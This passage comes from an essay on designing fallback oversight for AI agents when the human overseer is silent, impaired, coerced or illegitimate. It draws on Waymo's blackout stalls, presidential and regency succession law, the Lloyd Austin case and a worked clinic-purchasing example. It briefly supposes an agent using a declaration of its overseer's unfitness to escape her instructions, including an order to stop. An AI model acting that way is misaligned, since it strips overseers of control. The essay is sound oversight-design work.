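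At least three of the stationary cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the city that the surge of requests from the cars had also slowed this line, so the people who needed the cars moved had to wait as well.

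Waymo's remote workers were all at their desks that evening, but a long enough queue has the same effect as their absence. Suppose one person can answer 60 requests an hour and 70 arrive each hour. After three hours, 30 requests are waiting, and the next one will take half an hour to reach the front. A lone overseer can become unavailable in this way without leaving the room, most likely in an emergency, when many requests arrive at once.

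Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, "out of an abundance of caution". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, disputes Waymo's treatment of waiting as the cautious option. An automated vehicle that cannot continue should reach a safe state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith argues that pausing in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as one. On this view, a car that pauses there while it waits for help arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than Waymo claims. Smith also points out that if the outage had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any help.

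Waymo has since changed the default from waiting for a person to taking a pre-approved action. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise, and they can mark a region as having a blackout. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that a Waymo director told city supervisors the cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. This removes a human check when the streets are darkest and most chaotic, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle those junctions well alone. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but remote workers had confirmed some of them.

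### When stopping is impossible

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air and wait for help, so a system that switched itself off when the pilot collapsed could kill everyone on board. Emergency autoland systems, such as Garmin's for small aircraft, instead take over when a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops responding. The system picks an airport within range with a long enough runway and tolerable weather. It flies there while broadcasting its plan by radio, then lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

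Autoland, however, gives up the planned journey for a much smaller task, which is to land and park the aircraft. This works because the designers know what a safe ending looks like and can test thousands of landings in advance, but most office agents have no equivalent safe ending.

If the overseer stops answering, the clinic could have the agent place a single pre-approved order for two weeks of essential supplies and then stop. An unwatched agent would then spend money for minutes rather than days. But every false alarm would also fill the store cupboard, so the agent should place the order only after several days of silence, when a dead phone battery is no longer a likely explanation.

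### Holding one action and continuing the rest

A default can also apply to a single action. A selective hold delays an action awaiting approval and everything that depends on it, directly or through other actions, while the rest of the work continues. Suppose the clinic's agent is fitting out a vaccination room and has to buy a $900 fridge, order vaccines to go in it and restock the gloves. Only the fridge needs approval, and the overseer is not answering. The agent holds off on buying the fridge and the vaccines, which would spoil without it, but buys the gloves.

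The clinic still has to decide which actions need a check. Shi and DiFranzo recommend putting checks before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or that affect people other than the user. Steps that only read information may need none. They also warn that constant approval requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent. Fewer checks would also leave the overseer a shorter queue when she gets back.

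It is hard to know which branches are independent. The clinic pays for the gloves and the fridge from one bank account, so a week of small purchases might leave too little for the fridge, even though the two look unrelated. Waymo's jams show the problem on a larger scale. Each car's request for help is separate in the software, but some robotaxis were blocking others on the road, Smith observed, and a company that manages each car separately may struggle to work out which one to move first.

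### An absent overseer and an illegitimate one

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave. They give the highest priority to what they call being broadly safe, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. For example, Claude should not work against a properly authorised person who tells it to stop an action, even if it is confident that the person is wrong. But they also write that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and that excessive caution is as real a risk to them as harmful behaviour.

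These two positions are compatible because silence is not an order to stop. The clinic's agent should stop if the overseer tells it to, but while she is silent, her earlier instructions are still legitimate. An agent that keeps buying syringes within limits she approved last month is not undermining her oversight.

An illegitimate overseer is someone who answers without the right to, such as a thief who has the overseer's phone, or the overseer herself on the Saturday after the clinic dismissed her. The agent then has new instructions that it should not follow. This is harder to detect than silence, and detecting it is more urgent, because a thief can approve a $9,000 order.

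A fixed list of pre-approved purchases works in both situations, as long as nobody can change it with the overseer's login alone. If the clinic suspects that a thief has the login, it should also remove the login's power to approve orders. It can usually leave the power to stop the agent, because a malicious stop would do this clinic little harm for the first few days. If an agent guards something, as a security system does, the login should lose the power to stop it too, because a burglar would use that power first.

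The clinic should write its absence default down as a rule and have the payment system enforce it, even though a current model would often judge well without one. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they list conditions under which rules are better, including when errors would be severe and when the lack of a firm commitment gives people a reason to manipulate the model. An absence meets the second condition, because anyone who can convince a flexible agent that the overseer would have agreed can get an order past it.

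### Ten days at the clinic

Suppose the overseer is in a car accident on a Sunday night and cannot be reached for ten days. On a normal day, the agent places 39 small orders worth $3,000 in total and sends her one order above $500. One of the ten large orders in this period is for $2,000 of vaccines. The clinic has six days' stock of everything, new orders arrive quickly, and nobody buys supplies by hand. Each day, twelve patients need a dressing or an injection and eight need a vaccination.

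The clinic could have set the agent to stop at once, carry on as before, or continue with a pre-approved list. The list allows 15 small orders a day for essentials, which usually cost $1,000 and may not exceed $1,200. It also allows one vaccine order of up to $2,000.

| Default | Orders placed | Orders blocked | Usual spending | Most the agent can spend | Appointments postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
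| Stop at once | 0 | 400 | $0 | $0 | 80 |
| Carry on as before | 390 | 10 | $30,000 | $40,000 | 32 |
| Pre-approved list only | 151 | 249 | $12,000 | $14,000 | 0 |

If the agent stops at once, supplies run out after the sixth day, and the clinic postpones 20 appointments on each of the last four days. If the agent carries on, it keeps buying dressings, syringes, coffee and printer paper, but the vaccine order is above $500, so it waits for an overseer who is in hospital. The clinic then postpones eight vaccinations a day for four days.

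The pre-approved list is better for patients than carrying on, and it puts less money at risk. It blocks far more orders, but most of them can wait ten days. Compared with stopping at once, the list saves 80 appointments but risks up to $14,000 of unwatched spending. That would be $175 per appointment if the agent wasted every dollar, but most of the money would buy things the clinic needs.

These results depend heavily on the clinic having six days of stock. If the overseer were away for only two days, stopping would be the best of the three options, because it would cause no missed appointments and risk no money. The same would be true of the ten-day absence if the clinic kept ten days of stock. A bigger store cupboard and vaccine fridge might be the cheapest way to make stopping safe.

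The list could also fail in ways the table leaves out. The agent might confuse two listed products while the overseer isn't there to notice. If a supplier discontinued a dressing, the agent would have to hold its replacement because nobody had listed it.

### Stopping or continuing within limits

The best argument for automatic stopping is that nobody has to predict which supplies will be essential or whether two orders are independent. Stopping is also the right response if the agent has gone wrong, because an approved list would still let it order far too many syringes, up to whatever cap the clinic has set. People also notice when an agent stops. If supplies keep arriving on time, the clinic may take weeks to realise that nobody is in charge of ordering them, and in the meantime the agent can keep buying on the clinic's credit without supervision.

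But stopping harms people who had no part in the decision, such as the patient in the delayed ambulance. It also gives staff a reason to disable the safeguard. If the agent stopped after every missed daily check, about 18 times a year, somebody would probably respond to the third or fourth false stop by extending the timeout to a month.

False alarms do little harm if the agent keeps working within limits, so the clinic can use a short timeout. After one missed check, the agent would switch to the pre-approved list. If the overseer's phone had just run out of battery, the only consequence would be a late delivery of printer paper. After fourteen days without an answer, the agent would stop altogether. If she disappeared just after answering a check at noon, it could spend at most $8,000 before the next one, then $15,600 on listed essentials over the following 13 days and $2,000 on vaccines.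 The total would be $25,600, compared with $60,000 if it carried on as before for the full fourteen days.

For a task that people depend on, this staged arrangement seems better than an immediate stop. For a task that can wait, such as comparing suppliers' prices for next year, the list is not worth writing and the agent should just stop. An agent that may be faulty should also stop at once, unless its task, like an aircraft's flight, cannot be safely interrupted.

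The fourteen-day limit is necessary because the list alone would let the agent spend $438,000 a year on behalf of a dead woman. When the agent stops, the clinic will have about six days of essential supplies left, and somebody will have to place the next order by hand.

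## Deciding that a person can no longer serve

A timeout can't detect that an overseer is impaired or coerced if she still answers every check, so someone else has to decide that her approvals should stop counting.

The clinic needs an agreed procedure because everyone close to the decision may get it wrong. Some strokes and head injuries leave people unaware of their own symptoms, a condition called anosognosia, so the overseer may sincerely insist that she is well. A colleague who wants her job, or a thief who wants the clinic's money, may falsely claim that she is unfit. Her friends may see the problem and hide it out of kindness.

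### Garfield and Wilson

The original US Constitution passed the President's powers to the Vice President if the President became unable to use them. It did not define inability, name anyone to judge it, or explain how a President who recovered could take the powers back.

On 2 July 1881 a gunman shot President James Garfield, who lived for another 79 days. Everyone knew his wounds kept him from almost all official work, but Vice President Chester Arthur refused to stand in. Arthur belonged to a rival faction of Garfield's party, and the gunman had announced that he wanted Arthur to be President, so taking over would have looked like profiting from the shooting. Several members of the cabinet also feared that if Arthur took the President's powers even briefly, he would keep them for good, even if Garfield recovered.

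In October 1919 President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke that paralysed his left side. His wife, Edith, and his doctor, Cary Grayson, hid how ill he was, and she decided which papers and visitors reached him. Grayson would not certify that Wilson was disabled, and Vice President Thomas Marshall would not act without clear backing. Secretary of State Robert Lansing called cabinet meetings himself and suggested that Marshall stand in for Wilson, who forced Lansing to resign in February 1920. Wilson hoped for a time to run again and stayed in office until March 1921.

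In 1881 nobody doubted that Garfield was too ill to work, so better medical evidence would not have helped. His colleagues lacked a way to replace him temporarily that did not look like a coup. In 1919 the people with the best evidence also had the most reason to hide it, and the man who asked whether Wilson could still serve lost his job.

### How the Twenty-fifth Amendment works

The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, created two ways to transfer a President's powers. Section 3 covers voluntary transfers. The President writes to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, declaring that they are unable to do the job. The Vice President then becomes Acting President until the President writes again to take the powers back.

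Section 4 is for a President who can't or won't write that letter:

1. The Vice President and a majority of the cabinet's department heads, which today means at least eight out of 15, declare to the same two leaders in writing that the President is unable to do the job. Congress may create another body to take the cabinet's place.
2. The Vice President becomes Acting President immediately, without a vote in Congress.
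3. The President can reply in writing that no inability exists, and regains the powers unless the Vice President and a majority of the cabinet, or of the other body, object within four days.
4. If they object, Congress must meet within 48 hours, unless it is already in session, and has 21 days to decide.
5. If two-thirds of both houses vote that the President is unable to serve, the Vice President continues as Acting President. Otherwise the President regains the powers.

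A dispute can therefore last up to 27 days. The deadlines were a compromise between the two houses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 6* (2024). The Senate wanted to allow seven days for the objection, and its version gave Congress no deadline.

The rules make it fairly easy to displace a President for a few days but very hard to do so for longer. If every member votes, the President needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives to return to power. The President also returns if Congress declines to vote or misses its deadline (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Removing a President for misconduct takes fewer votes than keeping an unwilling one out under Section 4, because impeachment needs only a simple majority in the House before the Senate's two-thirds vote.

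The better reading is that the Vice President holds the powers throughout a dispute, although the wording leaves room for a President to argue that they return as soon as the letter of recovery arrives and that an objection takes them away again. In the text published by GPO (2017), the US government's printer, a vote against the President means that the Vice President "shall continue" as Acting President, which implies that the Vice President already held that role during the dispute. The account of the 1965 compromise also describes the Vice President as Acting President during the four days.

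But this reading is untested. The Supreme Court has never definitively interpreted the Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1*. The White House Transition Project's *Planning for Presidential Continuity* (2020) found mistaken interpretations of the Amendment in contingency plans from the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations. In a dispute, two people might give orders at once, each sincerely believing they were in charge. An AI agent could receive conflicting instructions in the same way, so its operator should decide in advance whose instructions the agent should follow.

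The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024) describes other gaps. Nobody can start Section 4 if the Vice President is also incapacitated. A President could fire cabinet members who voted for a declaration, or threaten to. A separate review body would be harder to intimidate, but Congress has never created one, and a President could veto a law creating one. The drafters left "inability" undefined so that later officials could deal with unforeseen cases. They did not mean it to cover unpopularity, incompetence, poor judgement or laziness.

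### How Presidents and their aides have used it

Presidents have used the voluntary route for routine medical procedures under anaesthetic. George W. Bush did so in 2002 and 2007, and Joe Biden in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) also counts Ronald Reagan's transfer of power before surgery in 1985. Reagan's letter, quoted in a White House file at the Reagan Library, mentioned "uncertainties" about whether Section 3 applied to such short periods. He handed over his powers but avoided saying clearly that he was using the Amendment.

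Four years earlier, on 30 March 1981, a gunman shot Reagan. While surgeons prepared to operate, aides debated using Section 3 and drafted the paperwork, according to DocsTeach, a US National Archives site for teachers. The Reagan Library's *The 25th Amendment* (2017) shows that they also prepared a Section 4 declaration for the Vice President and cabinet to sign. Nobody signed either document. According to a newspaper column in the Reagan Library's files, an aide, Richard Darman, told senior colleagues that they should not be considering the subject or the documents, and locked the papers in his safe. The columnist accused him of putting loyalty to Reagan above the Constitution's procedure.

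That criticism seems fair. Reagan recovered quickly, but no one formally held his powers while he was unconscious in surgery, and Darman had no role under the Amendment. If the clinic writes a procedure, the people allowed to start it should not have to go through anyone who works for the overseer.

A slower decline is harder to judge. In 1987 another aide, James Cannon, suggested that Reagan's new chief of staff, Howard Baker, consider Section 4, after hearing worrying reports about the President's behaviour. Baker watched Reagan, saw none of the behaviour Cannon had described, and dropped the idea, according to Little. Reagan revealed in 1994 that he had Alzheimer's disease, and people still dispute whether it began while he was in office. Baker may well have been right, but people with early dementia have good days, so one person's observations over a short time are weak evidence either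 way.

No one had used Section 4 as of March 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2026, *Trump Faces Calls for the 25th Amendment Over Public Tantrum* (Ornedo, 2026) reported public calls to use it against Donald Trump, but no declaration followed. In 59 years nobody has started a disputed transfer, including on the day when the case for one was clearest. The record therefore shows that a planned transfer lasting a few hours can work, but not how a disputed one would go.

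### A king and a prime minister

In Britain, the *Regency Act 1937* lets any three of five people declare in writing that the monarch is incapable "by reason of infirmity of mind or body". The five are the monarch's wife or husband, the Lord Chancellor, the Speaker of the House of Commons, and two senior judges, the Lord Chief Justice and the Master of the Rolls. The declaration must be based on evidence, including evidence from physicians. Three of them can also declare that the monarch is "for some definite cause not available", which would presumably cover a kidnapping. The next adult in line to the throne who meets the Act's conditions then becomes Regent.

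The first version of the bill had six declarers, including the person next in line. According to Hansard (1937), the official record of debates in Parliament, Geoffrey Mander objected that this put the heir in an awkward position by having them help decide whether to take the King's place. The Home Secretary, John Simon, agreed to remove the heir. Another member, Chuter Ede, wanted to remove the spouse too, arguing that George IV's estranged wife would have signed any certificate that deprived him of the throne. Simon kept the spouse because he wanted somebody who knew the monarch closely.

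The American rule is the opposite, because nobody can use Section 4 without the Vice President, who gains the power. This ensures that the successor is willing to serve, but it also gives an honest Vice President a reason to hesitate, as Arthur did. An office with real power should follow the British rule, provided someone separately checks that the successor is ready.

Members also argued about whether to allow evidence from people other than doctors. Ede and others considered incapacity a purely medical question. Archibald Sinclair replied that if people ever thought he was mad, he would want evidence from those who worked with him every day, and would want to give evidence himself. The final Act requires doctors' evidence but doesn't exclude anyone else's. The same rule seems right for an AI overseer, because a doctor can diagnose a concussion but a colleague is more likely to notice that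 the overseer has approved the same order three times.

A King who recovers gets his powers back only after three of the declarers declare that he is well enough, and he can't reclaim them by letter. The Act sets no deadline for that declaration and gives Parliament no vote. This protects a monarch much less than the Amendment protects a President, though a modern monarch also has much less personal power to lose. The Act has stronger rules for the stand-in than the Amendment does. A Regent can't approve a law that changes the order of succession, and the declarers can replace a Regent who also becomes incapable.

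For a lesser illness or a trip abroad, the monarch can delegate chosen powers to close relatives and revoke the delegation. George V was well enough to make a similar arrangement during his serious illnesses in 1928 and 1936. Simon pointed out that there was no way to appoint a Regent if a monarch suddenly became completely incapable.

Britain had no comparable procedure for its prime minister, who has far more power. When Covid-19 left Boris Johnson unable to work in April 2020, his foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, took over with what he later called "five minutes' notice", according to HuffPost UK. Johnson had earlier told him to deputise if necessary, but only verbally. Hallett (2025) found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, part of the official inquiry into the pandemic, that officials had no manual for the role. A senior official, Helen MacNamara, drafted a plan at about the time Johnson fell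 ill, but it covered only a short absence. She was also ill that spring, as were the health secretary, the head of the civil service and England's chief medical officer.

Hallett concluded that decisions continued "through good fortune rather than proper planning", mainly because Johnson had already ordered the first lockdown. If he had fallen ill two or three weeks earlier, it is unclear who would have made that decision. Raab also held back because, he told the inquiry, he had not wanted anyone to think he was enjoying the job too much. In March 2026 the UK government accepted Hallett's recommendation to set up formal cover for the prime minister, and left the prime minister to decide the arrangements.

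### Applying these rules to an overseer

A voluntary handover works well for an overseer who knows she is impaired, perhaps by a migraine or strong painkillers. If she also uses it for every dental appointment, nobody will see it as an admission of weakness. It doesn't help if she is in denial, and it is dangerous if somebody is coercing her, because he could make her hand over to him. She should therefore be able to hand over only to a stand-in the clinic chose beforehand.

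Requiring several declarers protects a healthy overseer from one ambitious colleague and makes it harder for one loyal friend to hide an overseer's illness. Coercion is harder for declarers to detect, because her approvals may look normal, and if they phone her, the person coercing her can listen. As with some burglar alarms, the clinic could give her a second login code that appears to work as usual but secretly makes the payment system hold her approvals.

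A declaration has to take effect immediately, since the agent keeps acting while people argue. The Amendment takes power from one person and gives it to another at the same time, because the US always needs somebody with a President's powers. But the clinic can separate these steps. It can stop the overseer's approvals immediately, let the agent keep buying from the pre-approved list, and take longer to give anyone else her authority.

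If she objects, an arbiter who had no part in the accusation should decide. The arbiter should see her in person and alone, so that she can speak freely if she is being coerced and get a fair hearing if she is in denial. The decision should have a deadline, or her opponents could win by delaying. She also needs a reliable way back, because nobody will step aside for something as brief as a migraine if they might never get the job back. Her statement that she has recovered should start a review but not restore her power to give approvals, since she may be mistaken or someone may have dictated it.

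### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a President, the clinic's overseer has a boss. The owner can remove her at any time, for almost any reason, without proving that she is ill. The clinic still needs a procedure, because the owner may be away, may be slow to believe bad news about a friend, and currently can't enforce a decision without the overseer's password. A founder who personally oversees the company's agents is more like a President, since nobody above them can step in.

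A small firm also has no cabinet. The clinic might find three declarers, such as the owner, the senior nurse and an outside bookkeeper. The first two see the overseer every day and may be her friends, so the bookkeeper is especially useful. In a business with only one worker, every declarer would have to come from outside.

Speed is a bigger difference. In a 27-day dispute, the clinic's agent would place 1,080 orders at its normal rate. Even if two declarers can reach each other within an hour, an agent that trades shares could lose a lot of money before they finish talking. Adding declarers would lengthen the delay. Slowing down the most dangerous actions is more effective, for example by holding every approved order above $3,000 until the next morning. Urgent orders would sometimes arrive a day late, but people would have time to notice a bad approval.

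If a declaration gives somebody control of the agent, a thief can fake one instead of stealing the overseer's password. Suppose each of the three declarers independently has a 5% chance of falling for a faked message. The thief succeeds about 14% of the time if one declarer is enough, and about 0.7% of the time if two must agree, though one very convincing email could fool them both. To limit what a thief could gain, the clinic should also ensure that a declaration never lets anyone change the agent's spending limits or the suppliers' bank details.

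The overseer's own login is another risk. A President who wants to stop a declaration must fire cabinet members in public, but an overseer with full administrator rights could delete the declarers from the system in seconds. She might do so because she is confused or somebody is forcing her. Neither she nor the stand-in, acting alone, should be able to change the list of declarers, just as a Regent can't change the succession.

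The comparison also leaves out the agent, which may be the first to notice that the overseer's approvals have become strange. It can report this as evidence and safely hold an order until somebody confirms it. But it should not count among those who can declare her unfit. It is even less suitable for that role than an heir to the throne, because it could use the declaration to escape her instructions, including an instruction to stop. For the same reason, she should keep her power to stop the clinic's agent throughout a dispute, even after her approvals no longer count.

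### A procedure for the clinic

| Step | Who can take it | What changes | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping aside | The overseer | The stand-in approves orders above $500 | Until she takes the role back |
| Hold | Any one declarer | Nobody can approve orders, and the agent buys only from the pre-approved list | 24 hours, and the same person can't repeat it for a month |
| Declaration | Any two declarers, in writing and with evidence | The agent returns to normal work, and the stand-in approves orders above $500 | 14 days |
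| Objection | The overseer | The agent returns to the list, and any other order needs approval from both her and the stand-in | Until the arbiter decides |
| Decision | The arbiter | Either she returns or the stand-in continues | Three working days to decide, then a new review after 30 days |

The arbiter could be the manager of another clinic, advised by a doctor who doesn't work with the overseer. The overseer should help choose both while she is well, and agree in writing to a medical examination if a dispute arises. If she later refuses the examination, the arbiter can still look at her recent approvals and hear her explanation. Writing the rules early also makes them look less like an attack on her. In 1937 one member of Parliament insisted that the regency bill must be aimed at the new King, George VI, because the government had introduced it before his coronation.

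The hold is deliberately easy to use. The nurse only has to say that she would like somebody to check an order, without accusing her colleague of being ill. That should make people less reluctant to act than Reagan's aides or Arthur were. An angry employee could use the hold to disrupt the clinic for a day, but the pre-approved list would keep patients supplied.

If the arbiter misses the deadline, neither side should win by default. The Amendment returns the President's powers in this situation, which is sensible for an elected leader, but here the same rule could restore an impaired overseer because a doctor was unavailable. Instead, the agent can keep to the pre-approved list and stop after fourteen days, which gives the owner time to appoint a new overseer in the ordinary way.

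### When the overseer objects

Suppose she falls off her bicycle on a Sunday and hits her head. On Monday she comes to work and says she feels fine. The agent requests the same $900 box of gloves three times, and she approves all three requests. It also confuses single syringes with boxes and requests a $4,800 order, which she approves too. The gloves ship within the hour, but the syringe order is above $3,000, so it waits overnight.

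At eight on Tuesday morning the senior nurse sees the approvals and asks about them. The overseer is annoyed and says everything is correct. The nurse places a hold, which stops the syringe order. By ten the bookkeeper has read the records, and the nurse and bookkeeper sign a declaration. The stand-in cancels the syringes and sends back two boxes of gloves.

The overseer objects at eleven. Her objection prevents the stand-in from approving anything alone, but it doesn't restore her own approvals. The arbiter has until eleven on Friday to decide. Until then the agent can spend at most $6,800 without further approval, $1,200 on each of four calendar days plus one $2,000 vaccine order. About 72 small orders, such as coffee and printer paper, will arrive late.

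The arbiter meets with her alone on Thursday. If the doctor has found a concussion, the stand-in continues and the arbiter reviews the case after 30 days, or sooner if the doctor says she has recovered. If she explains that the clinic is opening a second site and needs the extra supplies, she gets her authority back that afternoon. In that case, the clinic has late deliveries and an awkward week, but nobody has used the dispute to take control of its agent.

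The procedure works less well if she can't object. Two dishonest declarers could make their declaration while she is on a long flight, and the stand-in would have full approval powers until she landed. They would gain little unless the stand-in was also dishonest, and the payment system could reduce the risk further by sending every declaration to the owner. A more basic problem is that the clinic has never chosen a stand-in, so its declarers could remove the overseer's authority on Tuesday morning but couldn't transfer it to anyone.

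## Passing authority to a named successor

The clinic could quickly name a stand-in, but it would also have to decide what that person may do, when their authority starts and ends, and who takes over if the stand-in is also ill. US federal agencies have to settle these questions in writing under rules for continuity of operations.

### The federal rules

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)'s *Federal Continuity Directive* (August 2024), which replaced the 2017 edition, contains the current rules on running a continuity programme. They bind only federal agencies, but FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) offers a similar approach to all organisations, including private companies.

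The presidential policy behind FEMA's directive has since changed. President Biden issued a new National Continuity Policy on 19 January 2025, according to the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025). Two months later, President Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave officials 180 days to review all continuity policies and recommend changes. The directive still cites the policy that preceded Biden's, so some of its details may change.

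An agency starts by listing its essential functions, the work that directly serves its mission and can't wait even in a disaster. It then looks for weaknesses in each one, including single points of failure. The clinic has already done some of this in its pre-approved list, where dressings are essential and coffee is optional. But it could easily list buying vaccine as an essential function and forget to include watching the agent that buys it. FEMA has a separate category for activities that make essential functions possible, and the overseer's job belongs there.

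For each leadership post, the agency writes an order of succession, which must list at least three positions in the sequence they would take over. Where possible, leading departments must also include somebody who works far from the head of the organisation, so that one disaster is less likely to remove everyone on the list.

The clinic might list its pharmacist, its reception manager and the supplies manager of a clinic in another town as successors. It should leave out the owner, the senior nurse and the bookkeeper, because they can declare the overseer unfit and shouldn't gain her powers by doing so.

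FEMA wants the list to give positions instead of names, so that it stays correct when somebody changes jobs. This can fail in a small workplace. The pharmacist's post may be empty for three months, or the pharmacist may also run reception, so that only two people fill the three positions. The clinic should check every few months that a different person holds each position. It should also keep copies where the successors can reach them, because a list in the overseer's own email account is useless if she is missing.

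### Succession and delegation

The order of succession doesn't tell the pharmacist which orders she may approve. For that, the clinic needs a delegation of authority, a written grant of specified powers. Under the directive, it must state:

- the powers and any exceptions to them
- whether the recipient may pass them on
- what makes the delegation start and end
- how people will learn that it has started

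| | Order of succession | Delegation of authority |
|---|---|---|
| What it settles | Who takes over a role, and in what sequence | What somebody may do, and within what limits |
| When it applies | When the person in the role can't serve | Whenever its own terms say, even while that person is at work |
| At the clinic | The pharmacist, then the reception manager, then the outside supplies manager | The stand-in may approve orders up to $5,000 but may not change suppliers' bank details |
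| If it is missing | Nobody knows whose turn it is | The successor has the job but can't prove what it allows |

The overseer needs both a delegation of authority and an order of succession. Suppose she delegates her approvals to the pharmacist for the first two weeks of August, and the pharmacist breaks a leg on the third day. The delegation names nobody else, so the large orders stop. If there were only an order of succession, the reception manager would take over but might refuse to approve a $4,800 order because nobody had told her she could.

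The overseer can delegate some of her own work for a fortnight, but the clinic should write the order of succession, so that nobody can coerce her into changing it.

FEMA also encourages agencies to delegate to positions, but accepts that some powers need a named individual because they require training or certification. Overseeing an AI agent is probably one of these powers. If it is delegated to a position, a newly hired pharmacist gets a place on the list on her first morning, before anyone has shown her how the agent works.

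### Starting and ending the handover

The directive provides for two kinds of trigger. An active trigger is a decision by a leader. A passive trigger applies when no leader is available to decide, and staff act because conditions they agreed on in advance have been met. A lone overseer needs a passive trigger most, because an emergency such as a stroke could leave her unable to hand over authority herself.

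At the clinic, an announced holiday or a declaration of unfitness would be an active trigger, and three missed daily checks in a row could be the passive one. By the clinic's earlier estimate, three misses in a row would happen by chance only about once in 20 years, excluding holidays. Until the third miss, the agent would buy only from the pre-approved list, so a few days' delay would do little harm.

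Under FEMA's sample appointment letter, emergency staff have 12 hours to get essential functions running and may have to keep them going for 30 days. Twelve hours is quick for people who must travel to another building, but the clinic's agent places about 20 orders in that time. The government can assume that most of its work pauses until somebody does it, but an AI agent keeps acting, so the absence default has to limit the harm until the successor arrives.

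When a whole office is out of action, an agency can use devolution, which transfers authority and responsibility to staff at a distant site. Nobody has to travel, so the transfer can be almost immediate, and an agency can devolve some functions while keeping others. The staff at the other site must train every year and test their equipment from that site.

If a flood closed the clinic and cut off everyone nearby, the supplies manager in the other town could take over overseeing the agent. The comparison with a federal agency is weak here because that manager has a full-time job elsewhere and has never seen the clinic's stockroom. The clinic could test this arrangement by having the manager oversee the agent for one ordinary day each year while the usual overseer stays away from her phone.

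Before any emergency happens, agencies must also plan the return to normal work and appoint somebody to manage it. FEMA calls this return reconstitution, and recommends that its manager have no other emergency duties. Reconstitution may end in what FEMA calls a "new normal", with a different building or different people. If the overseer has died, the clinic's new normal is a permanent replacement. If the overseer comes back after ten days, the stand-in should go through the approvals she gave and the orders she held in a short meeting, then hand back authority at a fixed time.

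### Lloyd Austin in hospital

In January 2024 the US Defense Department had a deputy, a legal rule of succession and a standing delegation, but the deputy still ran the department for two days without knowing why. The department's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), reconstructed the events from 49 sworn interviews and over 56 million items of data.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had prostate surgery under general anaesthetic on 22 December 2023. He transferred authority to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, for one day but didn't tell her or his senior staff about the operation. On 1 January he went back to hospital by ambulance with severe pain. He told a security officer that "we're not notifying anybody" and had his meetings cancelled for 48 hours. He expected to leave within hours and did not transfer his authority.

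On 2 January his condition worsened and doctors moved him to intensive care. Stewart and Ali of Reuters report that his staff transferred authority to Hicks at 2:22 p.m., and that he had received drugs that morning that could affect his thinking. The staff said they transferred authority because he had lost access to secure communications. Hicks was on holiday in Puerto Rico, and nobody told her that he was in hospital.

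Austin's chief of staff, Kelly Magsamen, learned of it that afternoon but was at home with flu and could get little information about his condition. She told Hicks's chief of staff and the White House on the afternoon of 4 January. Austin took his powers back at 7 p.m. the next day without consulting his doctors.

A standing delegation from February 2021 already let Hicks use all of the Secretary's powers except those that the law reserves for him, such as his place in the military chain of command. The reserved powers pass by succession. Under a federal statute, the deputy becomes Acting Secretary when the Secretary dies, resigns or can't do the job, without a letter or an announcement.

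The department also had a customary "transfer of authorities" for duties that need constant secure communications, including air defence, missile defence and nuclear command. The staff used this routine procedure on 2 January, so it looked like an ordinary handover to Hicks, and she didn't realise that she was Acting Secretary. She therefore didn't notify Congress immediately. The inspector general found that both she and Austin had failed in their duty to do so, though the department questioned whether the duty applied in this situation.

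On 5 January the Pentagon announced that Hicks had been ready to act for Austin "if required", although by the inspector general's reading of the law she had already been acting for him for three days.

An automatic succession rule prevents a gap in legal authority, but the successor may not know that she has taken over. The clinic should tell the pharmacist that she is in charge, why, and for roughly how long, and ask her to accept. If she hasn't replied within four hours, the system should send the request to the reception manager. The pharmacist needs to know that the overseer is in hospital but not why, which would protect the privacy that Austin wanted.

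The department began changing its procedures on 8 January and ordered a 30-day internal review. The review led to Directive 3020.53, issued on 28 May 2024, and a training plan for successors. The inspector general called these significant improvements but made 20 more recommendations, all of which the department accepted. The directive didn't define "medically incapacitated" well enough or deal with opioids and sedatives. It also left the decision about when to take powers back mainly to the Secretary. After taking his powers back, Austin had two further procedures under sedation, on 6 and 8 January, and nobody considered another transfer.

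The inspector general suggested objective triggers for transferring authority, such as an ambulance ride or a hospital admission. These would sometimes transfer it unnecessarily, but staff would no longer have to judge whether their boss was seriously ill while he was telling them to keep quiet.

Even with the new directive, the department failed to tell Congress about two transfers of authority in June 2024, according to *Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin Went MIA Twice Last Year* (2025). The article, from the conservative outlet The Federalist, quotes the inspector general's report.

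### Sponsors for Microsoft's agents

The closest thing to an order of succession for AI agents is in Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Entra is the system that many companies use to manage logins and permissions, and Agent ID gives each AI agent an identity of its own. Microsoft separates technical control of an agent from responsibility for it:

| Role | Who can hold it | Required? | What the holder can do |
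|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Individuals or software accounts | No | Change the agent's settings and credentials, and disable, delete or re-enable it |
| Sponsor | Individuals or certain groups | Yes, when somebody creates the agent | Decide whether the agent is still needed, request access for it, change its sponsors, and disable it or delete it reversibly |
| Manager | An individual in the organisation's hierarchy | No | Request access for the agent's user account |

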